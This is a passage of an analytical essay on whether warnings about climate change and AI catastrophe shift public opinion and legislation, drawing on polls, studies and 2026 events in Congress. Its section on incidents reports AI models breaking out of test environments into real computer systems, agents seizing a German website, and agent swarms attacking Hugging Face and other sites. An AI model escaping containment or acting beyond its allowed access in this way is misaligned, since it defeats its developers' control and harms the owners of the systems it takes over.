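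Gore's film may have worsened the partisan division over global warming, but it can't have started it. *The Heat Over Global Warming* (Rosentiel, 2006) reported that attitudes were already "deeply divided along partisan lines" in a Pew poll taken as the film was opening. Gallup's *Did Hollywood's Glare Heat Up Public Concern About Global Warming?* (2007) found that the share of Americans who worried a great deal about it had fallen from 40% to 33% in 2001, shortly after Bush took office, mostly because Republicans worried less. Gallup suggested that Bush's skepticism might have influenced them.

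Gore doesn't deserve much credit for the later rise in concern either. The share of Americans who worried a great deal about warming rose from 26% in 2004 to 36% in March 2006, before the film opened nationally, and to 41% a year later. Hurricane Katrina, in August 2005, may explain part of the increase. Pew found that the share who blamed human activity for warming jumped from 41% to 50% while the film was in theaters, but Gallup, asking its own version of the question, found 61% in both 2003 and 2007.

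An essay published by Common Dreams (2009) argues that Gore probably influenced elite opinion much more than public opinion, which had been stable for most of two decades. The partisan divide could still have widened, because average concern can stay the same when one party becomes more worried and the other less.

### Republicans' reaction to Democrats

Merkley and Stecula (2020) make the most detailed case, in *Party Cues in the News*, that Democratic politicians increased Republicans' skepticism about climate change. They combined nearly 200 polls that asked about climate change in different ways into a quarterly measure of skepticism for 2001 to 2014 and an annual one for 1986 to 2014. They also used software to measure possible causes of skepticism in news coverage, including messages from each party's politicians.

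A *time-series* analysis like this asks whether one measure moves with, or just after, another. In a simplified form, it estimates an equation such as:

*skepticism this quarter = a × skepticism last quarter + b × Democratic messages + c × Republican messages + d × other influences*

The first term is there because opinion changes slowly, so last quarter's skepticism is the best guide to this quarter's. If *b* is above zero, more Democratic messages in the news tend to go with higher skepticism than past skepticism would predict. Merkley and Stecula found that messages from party politicians, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in skepticism, including among Republicans. They interpret this as backlash against *out-group cues*, which are signs that a message comes from the other side.

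The method's main limit is that fourteen years provide only 56 quarters of data, and the possible causes tend to rise together. In 2009, for example, Democrats in Congress talked more about climate change as they pushed a bill to cap carbon emissions, but industry groups also fought the bill, Republican politicians attacked it, and the country was in a deep recession. With so little data, an equation can't be used to reliably identify which of these changed Republicans' minds. It also can't show whether the people who became skeptical were the ones who had heard Democrats speak.

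Merkley and Stecula therefore ran an experiment, giving party cues to some of 3,000 Americans recruited through a website for small paid tasks. It is evidence that such cues can change opinion, but not that they caused most of the change over 14 years. Their argument also has little to do with how the warnings were worded. If they are right, a dry speech by a Democratic senator could put Republicans off as surely as Gore's film, and choosing calmer language about AI wouldn't solve the problem.

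### Other explanations for the climate divide

Republicans may simply have followed their own leaders. Meyer (2018), in *Political Parties and Climate Change Skepticism*, compared states where a Republican narrowly won the governorship with states where a Republican narrowly lost. The winner's party in such close races is nearly random, so the two groups of states should be alike on average. Republicans were about 11 to 16 percentage points less likely to believe in global warming after a Republican win, and Democrats' beliefs didn't change.

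Meyer found that Republican governors made Republicans more skeptical than Democratic governors did, the opposite of what we would expect if Republicans were mainly reacting against Democrats. Governors may not behave like national politicians, so this doesn't refute Merkley and Stecula, but it suggests that a party's own leaders matter at least as much as its opponents.

The recession is a weaker explanation. A Yale study of 1,043 people, as summarized by NCEL, a network of American state legislators who work on the environment, found no link between local economic decline and climate beliefs. Between 2008 and 2011, people's views did shift along with their member of Congress's environmental voting record. This is consistent with voters following politicians, though the influence also runs the other way.

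General polarization can't fully explain conservatives' doubts about climate change either. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared their views on climate change and evolution, two subjects on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. Conservatives who followed the news more closely were more skeptical about climate change, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution. If they were rejecting science in general, or anything liberals believe, the pattern should have been the same for both subjects. Tesler concludes that conservatives doubt climate change largely because of what political leaders say about it.

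People may also deny a problem because they dislike the proposed solution, which psychologists call *solution aversion*. Climate rules threatened to raise fuel prices, and Republicans tend to oppose taxes and regulation. But they also opposed taxes and regulation in 1999, when most of them were concerned about global warming, so this dislike can explain the change in their views only if politicians or lobbyists made the cost more obvious.

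Fossil fuel companies and their allies spent decades doing that while also casting doubt on the science. The evidence about party leaders doesn't count against this explanation, because the industry could have worked through them. Paying for think tanks and helping elect friendly politicians would appear in the data as a change in what politicians say. Gore probably made the climate divide somewhat worse, but I think Republican leaders and the industry behind them did more.

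### How well the comparison fits AI

Trippenbach and colleagues think Hiroshima and the Second World War made nuclear danger easier to picture than an AI takeover. They also point out that people who remembered the war created the nuclear treaties of the 1950s and 1960s and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

Memories of the war may have helped diplomats agree on the treaties, but they didn't make viewers of *The Day After* change their views on policy. They may even have limited how much fear the film could add, since three-quarters of Americans already expected a nuclear war within a few years in late 1981. Concern about climate change rose between 2004 and 2007 even though it had no precedent like Hiroshima, so people can come to fear something that hasn't happened to them.

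A bigger difference is how the two governments responded to the warnings. Some of Reagan's officials had played down the danger before the film, but afterward Shultz called nuclear war unacceptable and Reagan called it horrible. Their dispute with the freeze campaign was about how to prevent it. President Trump calls AI catastrophe a hoax, so the AI debate is closer to the climate debate in 2001, when a president's doubts seem to have lowered concern within his own party. By this comparison, Trump's post threatens Republican support for AI oversight more than Musk or Bernie Sanders does.

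AI safety campaigners could have an advantage over climate campaigners, because safety testing would cost a few large companies money without raising the price of gasoline. A worldwide halt to AI development would cost far more.

No warning about AI is likely to get the audience that ABC had for *The Day After*. More than half of American adults watched the two-hour film on the same night, when there were only a few channels. Jacob Coxon's post had more views, but most people probably saw it alongside someone's reply to it.

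Climate polling also suggests that a president's influence on his party has limits. Republicans became less worried after Bush took office, but Gallup found that their concern had rebounded since 2004, while he was still president.

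## Whether fear of AI is dividing by party in the United States

Fear of AI may be starting to split Americans as climate change did. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figure was 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives.

Concern about AI used to be three points higher among conservatives than among liberals, but it is now 17 points higher among liberals. Opinion is dividing by party because liberals have become more worried, while conservatives have stayed about where they were. There is no sign in these figures of a conservative backlash like the one on climate change, where the party gap grew mostly because Republicans became less concerned.

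### How solid the trend is

YouGov's spring 2026 survey had 1,099 respondents, so a group of about 300 liberals or conservatives has a margin of error of roughly seven points. If the surveys behind the trend were about that size, chance could explain the conservatives' small lead in 2023 and their one-point drop since, but not the 19-point rise among liberals.

The split by party looked much smaller in the spring. In a YouGov (2026) poll conducted from 31 March to 2 April 2026, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might wipe out humanity, a difference well within the margin of error. Independents were the least concerned, at 38%, and 22% of them weren't sure.

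The parties may have drawn apart over the summer, and ideology may also divide people more sharply than party does, since many Democrats call themselves moderates. A 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives doesn't imply an equally large gap between Democrats and Republicans.

Comparing 2023 with 2026 also leaves out the years between. In a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults, reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, only 36% were concerned that AI would end the human race. That is lower than either group's figure in 2023, so concern probably fell and then recovered. Concern among conservatives may also have fallen and then returned to its 2023 level.

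### Why the polls give such different numbers

In separate polls in 2026, pollsters reported that 27%, 45%, 63% and 73% of Americans feared that AI could destroy humanity. The figures differ mostly because the pollsters asked different questions.

The lowest figure, from Jain, is the share of voters who thought extinction was likely, while YouGov's 45% is the share who were concerned about it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could call it unlikely and still be very concerned. Respondents can also read "how concerned are you about the possibility" as a question about how worried they are in daily life or about how bad the outcome would be.

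The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, which asked about future AI systems that "could potentially threaten human survival". People can believe in a potential threat without expecting anyone to die from it. YouGov also offered a "not sure" option, which 18% of respondents chose, while all but 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave an answer.

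In the September Politico poll of about 2,000 adults, 63% saw at least a "moderate" chance of destruction by AI (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Only 17% were almost certain that AI could wipe everyone out.

Republicans seem more willing to fear AI than technology in general. A month before its spring poll, YouGov asked about the danger that any technology would end the human race. According to YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect*, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. When the spring poll asked about AI, the Republican figure was 11 points higher and the gap between the parties was smaller.

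The answers a poll offers matter just as much for policy. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify pausing development. Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, and only 30% wanted companies to stop until somebody could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, while 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In October an AP-NORC poll found that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). People can hold that view without wanting a pause or any law.

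The rise from 45% in April to 73% in September therefore doesn't mean that the September warnings frightened another 28% of Americans. Quinnipiac did repeat one question from March, on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and 53% expected more harm, little changed from before Jacob Coxon's resignation. That question wasn't about extinction, but the result shows that a month of alarming news didn't shift every opinion about AI.

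### The danger, regulation and particular rules

Whether the parties look divided depends on whether pollsters ask about the danger, about regulation in general or about particular rules.

| Question | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI at least somewhat risky for society | Wisconsin, July 2026 | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| Concerned AI will end the human race | YouGov, spring 2026 | 52% | 48% | 4 |
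| At least a moderate chance AI destroys humanity | Politico, September 2026 | 70%* | 60%* | 10 |
| Risks of AI "very serious" | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, early 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Mandatory standards over no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| Safety testing before release | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 72% | 72% | 0 |
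| Pause AI development | Politico, September 2026 | 58%* | 44%* | 14 |
| Export controls on AI | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 61% | 72% | −11 |

*Harris and Trump voters instead of Democrats and Republicans.

The parties mostly agree that AI poses a danger but disagree about how serious it is. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found almost no party difference in the share of people who thought AI was at least somewhat risky. Clearer Thinking, which surveyed people about 16 AI-related worries, also found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* reports that in September, the share who called the risks "very serious" was 24 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans.

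The September poll came after weeks of alarming news, so the gap may have been smaller in July. But YouGov's spring survey had already shown the same pattern on other subjects. On AI replacing human jobs, 59% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans were very concerned, while 81% and 79% were at least somewhat concerned. A party gap in strong concern matters because people who are only somewhat worried about an issue are less likely to base their vote on it.

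The parties differ more over regulation in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reported that in February and March 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Part of that gap probably reflects opinions of President Trump, since a Democrat who says the government has done too little is also criticizing him.

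But the parties differed over regulation before his second term. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed about 500 county, city and township officials in 2022 and again in 2023. Democrats and Republicans expected similar effects from AI, but in 2022, 75% of Democrats supported regulating it, compared with 43% of Republicans. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, support was 84% among Democrats and 68% among Republicans. The gap halved because support rose more among Republicans, which shows that party differences over AI can also shrink.

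The parties are often close together on particular rules. The best evidence comes from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) by the AI Policy Institute, which polls the public on AI and publishes the results for policymakers. The institute ran the survey itself in June 2026, with 1,007 likely voters from online panels that people choose to join. Many of the questions made respondents choose between two policies.

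Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Some who chose the ban over no regulation must therefore have wanted some kind of regulation more than a ban.

The wording favored the winning options. The option for standards promised protection against biological weapons and AI that evades human control, while the option for no regulation made users responsible for anything illegal. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how the institute asked, so the exact level of support means little. The party comparisons are more useful because Democrats and Republicans read the same wording.

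Democrats and Republicans were equally supportive of testing before release, and five points apart on a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. Republicans were more supportive of security rules such as export controls and national security tests, and Democrats were more supportive of international coordination. With only about 340 Republicans in the sample, chance could easily produce a gap of seven points, so most of these differences are too small to interpret. These results fit what Engagious found in its dial tests, where conservatives preferred specific rules to the idea of "more regulation".

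Quinnipiac's September poll supports the same conclusion. It found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The other 14% opposed the rule or gave no opinion. Assuming Republicans are about a third of adults, about 58% of them would have supported the rule even if everyone in that 14% were Republican.

Broad support for a rule can also be weakly held. In YouGov's spring survey, 31% of people supported a federal ban on state AI laws, 40% opposed one and 30% weren't sure. When the AI Policy Institute offered a middle option, letting states act until Congress does, half of voters chose it and only 16% wanted to bar states entirely. Many people have no settled view on such questions, and a trusted politician could still sway them.

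### Why AI hadn't divided people before

Neither party had focused much on AI before 2026, and *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They randomly assigned some participants to read a statement about AI and automation by an invented politician, while a control group read nothing.

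One statement predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology, another predicted job losses and promised to protect workers, and a third combined the two. All participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, which matched the three statements.

The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But no statement made people more willing to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness by about three points, and the pessimistic one had no clear effect. Overall, 43% said they would sign, but only about 3% did.

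The statements also tended to move people away from their initial views. Optimists responded more to bad news about jobs, and pessimists to good news. Among people still willing to sign a petition, those who read the optimistic or the balanced statement became more likely to support the balanced petition. Battiston and colleagues conclude that parties, which usually look for issues that divide voters, had little to gain from a strong position on AI. They add that politicians couldn't tell who would win or lose from the technology.

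The result is encouraging for anyone who fears that arguing about AI will polarize the public, but it has limits. The statements were about jobs, not extinction. The study measured polarization by the popularity of the two more extreme petitions, not by the distance between parties. Most importantly, the politician was fictional and had no party, so the experiment tested whether arguments about AI divide people but not whether famous messengers do.

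The effects had also disappeared in a follow-up survey a couple of months later. By September 2026, Trump and leading Democrats had since taken opposite sides.

Even so, neither party had clearly won the issue by the spring of 2026. In April, 51% of voters told Fox News (2026) that Democrats would handle AI better and 46% chose Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have, and that 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at Annenberg, said "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do".

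### What could have opened the gap

**Famous speakers.** As Elon Musk, who has long warned about AI, became a Republican hero, conservatives grew less worried about AI and liberals grew more worried. If people took their views on AI from celebrities they like, the opposite should have happened. Bernie Sanders could have raised concern among liberals, but he wrote to the AI companies only in August 2026, when more than half of Democrats were already concerned about extinction. Scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who have no strong party identity, should have made both sides more worried.

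Trump's "hoax" post of 14 September is the clearest signal any party leader has sent about AI catastrophe. YouGov interviewed people four to seven days later and found that only 29% of Republicans called the risks "very serious". The post may have lowered that figure, but nobody can tell without results from the same question asked beforehand. In the Politico poll, published two days after the post, 60% of Trump's voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI would destroy humanity, but many of them had probably answered before he posted.

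Which party holds the White House may matter more than any one statement. In 2023, under President Biden, conservatives were about as worried as liberals. Under Trump, liberals have to trust a president they dislike to control a dangerous technology. This would explain why liberals have become more worried and conservatives haven't. If so, the gap should shrink or reverse under a Democratic president.

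Fear of losing to China explains disagreement about slowing AI development better than it explains disagreement about the danger. A person can believe that AI might kill everyone and still want America to build it first. According to Goddard, Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead of other countries. In the same poll, 40% of them wanted to keep building powerful AI for its benefits, compared with 28% of Harris voters.

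But China may explain less of the gap over a pause than it seems to. Harris voters were 14 points more likely than Trump voters to want a pause, and 10 points more likely to see AI as a serious danger. If worry about the danger leads people in both parties to want a pause at similar rates, most of the gap comes from disagreement about the danger.

Liberals may fear AI more because they distrust the people building it, especially since some of those people have allied themselves with Trump. In YouGov's spring survey, 54% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were very concerned about AI concentrating power in technology companies. If distrust mainly led people to dismiss warnings as marketing, Democrats should have been less worried about extinction, but they weren't. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, yet only 26% of the Politico poll's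 respondents thought those leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt.

This would also fit Quinnipiac's finding that 52% of Americans worried more about humans using AI for harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. Many people may see the danger as a company or government with too much power, which is closer to Sanders's argument than to Musk's warning of a demon.

Familiarity with AI is a poor explanation for why conservatives are less worried about it than liberals. In March 2026, 28% of very conservative Americans used AI regularly, compared with 18% of very liberal ones (YouGov, 2026). But in an earlier YouGov poll, 63% of people who often used AI were concerned about it ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used it. If that pattern still held, conservatives should have been the more worried group.

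The trend alone can't confirm or rule out any of these explanations, or isolate the effect of celebrities. Suppose that AI's growing abilities would have raised concern by 10 points in both groups, and that famous liberals' warnings then raised it by another 9 among liberals but lowered it by 11 among conservatives. Concern would go from 42% to 61% among liberals and from 45% to 44% among conservatives, as YouGov found. In that case, the nearly flat trend among conservatives would hide a serious backlash against the warnings. But the result would be the same if the warnings had no effect, liberals became 19 points more worried because they distrusted Trump with AI, and conservatives' views barely changed.

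More frequent polls would help only a little. If YouGov had asked its question every day in September 2026, the results could have shown whether conservatives' concern dropped after 14 September. But Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei's essay and Trump's reply all came within a week, so any of them could have caused a change.

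## Whether public alarm becomes safety law

Even if famous warnings moved public opinion, that alone wouldn't produce a law. In early October 2026, 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters wanted stricter government regulation of AI, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 in *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). Congress still hasn't passed a law on the safety of advanced AI.

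### Why a majority isn't enough

Legislators worry more about which issues might change how people vote than about what people would say in a poll. Suppose 80% of a district supports mandatory safety testing and 20% opposes it. Only 1% of the supporters would switch their vote over the issue, but 5% of the opponents would, perhaps because they work for AI companies or own shares in them. Voting for the bill would gain a legislator 0.8% of the electorate (80% × 1%) and lose 1% (20% × 5%), so a legislator who wants to be reelected would vote no.

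If a famous person's warning raises support to 85% but the share of supporters who vote on the issue stays the same, the legislator gains 0.85% and loses 0.75%, so the bill is barely worth supporting. If the warning instead changes nobody's mind but makes 3% of supporters vote on the issue, the gain is 2.4% and the loss is still 1%. In this example, raising salience helps the bill far more than winning over a twentieth of the district, but a survey experiment that measured only support would show no effect.

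In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Lax and Phillips (2012) compared American state laws with public opinion on 39 policies. The laws matched what the majority wanted only about half the time, though more often on prominent issues.

Opponents of AI regulation also have money. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in funding when it launched in August 2025. It then supported candidates from both parties, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

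By the most direct measure, AI drove few votes in the 2026 midterms. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI was "the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote". In the NBC exit poll, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, but voters can call several things major factors, while Buchanan's figure seems to come from a list where AI had to compete with everything else. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), published just before the election, reported Gallup polling in which the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities.

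People do care about data centers, and both local votes and Congress have reflected that. Voters passed 27 local measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in these votes. In the week after Jacob Coxon's resignation, the House leadership planned a vote on a narrow data center bill but none on the risk of extinction from AI.

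### The cross-party list of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute designed its October 2025 statement to avoid looking partisan. The conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed it, as did Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Hardin's announcement for the institute also lists Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under both George W. Bush and Obama, along with evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, five Nobel laureates, and Prince Harry and Meghan.

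The one-sentence text calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. It doesn't mention extinction, so it isn't strictly a catastrophe warning, though many of its signers have given such warnings elsewhere.

The text was so short that people could sign it for very different reasons. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained that AI companies would "turn us all into slop junkies". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, cited the developers' own view that the technology could cause human extinction. Russell also said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", although the announcement's headline called it a prohibition. These differences don't matter on a petition, but anyone drafting a bill would have to resolve them.

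Journalists led with the famous names. Even Transformer, a newsletter about AI whose publisher takes donations from the institute, ran the headline *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, which named no scientist. Neither that headline nor *Fortune*'s, about Prince Harry and Bannon, named a Democratic politician.

The Future of Life Institute released a poll with the statement. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of 2,000 American adults thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. The survey ran from 29 September to 5 October, before the public had seen the statement, so the result can't be an effect of the campaign, though it may be why the organizers thought a ban would be popular.

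Max Tegmark, the institute's president, also overstated the result when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 95% is everyone who didn't say it should be developed "as quickly as possible", including people who were content with moderate regulation.

Neither the administration's position nor voters' priorities moved much after the warning. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had dismissed existential risk shortly before it, and David Sacks had accused an Anthropic executive of "fear-mongering" a week before. In June 2026, eight months after the warning, only 6% of voters named AI among their top two issues. Search data wouldn't help much to show an effect either, because searches for "AI regulation" had already begun to rise in August 2025.

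The statement's main legacy may be the ban on superintelligence it called for. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with the same central demand. But Sanders attributed the urgency to that summer's incidents and to warnings from AI insiders, not to the statement.

### A warning from somebody nobody knew

Coxon had no list of famous supporters and no publicist. On 8 September 2026 he wrote seven posts, which had 169 million views five days later. The software blogger paddo calculates in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that this was 28 times as many views as Jan Leike got. Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 with a similar complaint that the company was neglecting safety. He was much better known in the field than Coxon, so fame can't explain the difference.

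Coxon's words were blunter, and he posted after a summer of alarming incidents. His former colleagues also backed him within hours. Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Dario Amodei, the head of the company Coxon had denounced, then said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him".

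This suggests that a warning can spread without a celebrity, but it needs something that makes strangers pay attention. Coxon had the name of a famous employer, which he had just left at his own expense. Celebrities such as Matt Damon joined in only afterward.

Coxon's case does not show that unknown insiders do better than famous people. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) names Geoffrey Hinton, Leike and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as insiders who had raised the alarm before him. Few people remember the resignations that went nowhere, so his success does not show how well public resignations usually work.

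### Nineteen days in Congress

On 4 September, shortly before the resignation, Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that the Senate was in recess and that House leaders had just cut two weeks from the calendar for the midterm campaign. Sanders, Casar and Representative Lori Trahan had called for hearings on the July attack on Hugging Face, and 20 representatives had signed a letter to the Speaker. A congressional aide said such requests had disappeared "into the August recess void".

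Sanders and Casar announced their proposed ban four days before Coxon posted anything, though news reports from the following week can give the impression that he inspired it. The bill would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, similar to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

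Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, had responded to Coxon by calling for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. On 10 September, Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week.

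The push for legislation then stalled. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation", and on 14 September President Trump called the danger a hoax. By 15 September the Senate had several AI proposals and no date for a vote on any of them, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). A day later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window to act before the election as "essentially shut". On 29 September, Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, who were negotiating the bipartisan bill, confirmed that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

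The warning drew more of legislators' attention to AI for about two weeks, but apparently not enough of voters' attention to make delay politically risky. Some Democrats promised to make AI a priority if they won a majority. The party did well in November, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the result could bring a federal standard, though not an end to the patchwork of state laws. If it does, the September warning may deserve some credit for making AI a priority for the party. But AI was already becoming a campaign issue before the warning. A Washington Post count, summarized by the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), found AI or data centers on candidates' websites in 40% of races by mid-August. Most Democrats who raised AI wrote about harms such as job losses and danger to children, while three-quarters of the Republicans who did so wrote about China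 and national security.

The most dramatic part of the warning also put off a senior Democrat on one House committee, who told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions "usually" undermined their own credibility. The same Democrat still agreed that Congress needed a better grip on AI and supported a special committee to study it.

### The laws that did pass

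California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for the most advanced AI, and all three did so before Coxon resigned.

| Measure | Date | Main provisions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027 |
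| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Introduced September 2025 | Federal program to assess and monitor AI systems | Not law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed September 2026 | Ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced development | Not law |

California's law can't be a response to the October 2025 statement, because Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law three weeks earlier. New York's legislature had passed its bill in June 2025. Illinois legislators normally finish their session at the end of May, so they probably voted before the attack on Hugging Face. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the New York law, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law.

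Catastrophe warnings did influence the California law, but slowly. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, and it covers models that escape their developer's control. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, had earlier written SB 1047, a stronger bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction, backed that bill through its political arm.

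Wiener presented the second bill in much milder terms, as commonsense guardrails that would let innovation continue. The law's definitions still covered the danger that famous scientists had warned about, but the public argument for it was about transparency. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would say the law requires so little because the argument was milder. Another interpretation is that California wouldn't have a law at all without the milder argument. One state's experience isn't enough to tell which is right, especially since the second bill also required less of the companies than the first.

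Warnings about AI's present harms can win political support that warnings about extinction don't. In March 2026, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute to train crisis counselors and set up a form for reporting harm from companion chatbots.

In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham responded to the alarm by calling on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a speech his office published on 30 November 2026 as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. However, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants these principles to come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had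 asked for in September. Burnham has done more than most famous people who warn about losing control of AI, because he has proposed a remedy, but it isn't yet binding on anyone.

### Incidents in the same months

It is hard to credit any warning in 2026 with changing policy, mainly because AI systems were doing alarming things at the same time. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). On 4 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German website in May and used it as a message board.

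Some sponsors said the incidents had moved them. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked for a vote on their bill a week after Coxon's posts. The part of their letter quoted in Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, cites "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked public websites and "removed lingering doubts", but doesn't mention Coxon. Sanders cited both the incidents and the warnings. He called for a pause after reading essays on the Hugging Face attack, then, after Coxon's posts, said that "the very people building this technology" admitted the danger.

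The order of events suggests that Coxon's warning had some effect of its own. The Hugging Face attack had been public for weeks when Irwin found Congress uninterested, and dozens of members spoke up only after Coxon did. But the report about the German website came out on the same day as Irwin's article, so legislators might have reacted to that report even without the warning. Leike's warning in 2024 reached a much smaller audience, which may mean that warnings do better after an incident. The incidents and Coxon's warning probably worked together, because the incidents made the danger believable and a person who had quit over it gave the press a story.

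Congress has usually needed more than a forecast to act. Solender points out that its recent large bipartisan laws, on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns, came in the two years after the pandemic began and a mob attacked the Capitol. If AI follows that pattern, warnings may matter mostly because they help get a bill ready before the next serious incident.

### Laws written in alarm

Alarm can also produce a law that does little good. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the Sanders–Casar bill would reach existing systems because it also bans AI with listed "precursor" traits. The magazine opposes most regulation, but its objection is serious because the penalty is 20 years in prison. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress. Hearings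 and amendments can fix an overbroad bill if legislators don't rush to pass it while the public is frightened.

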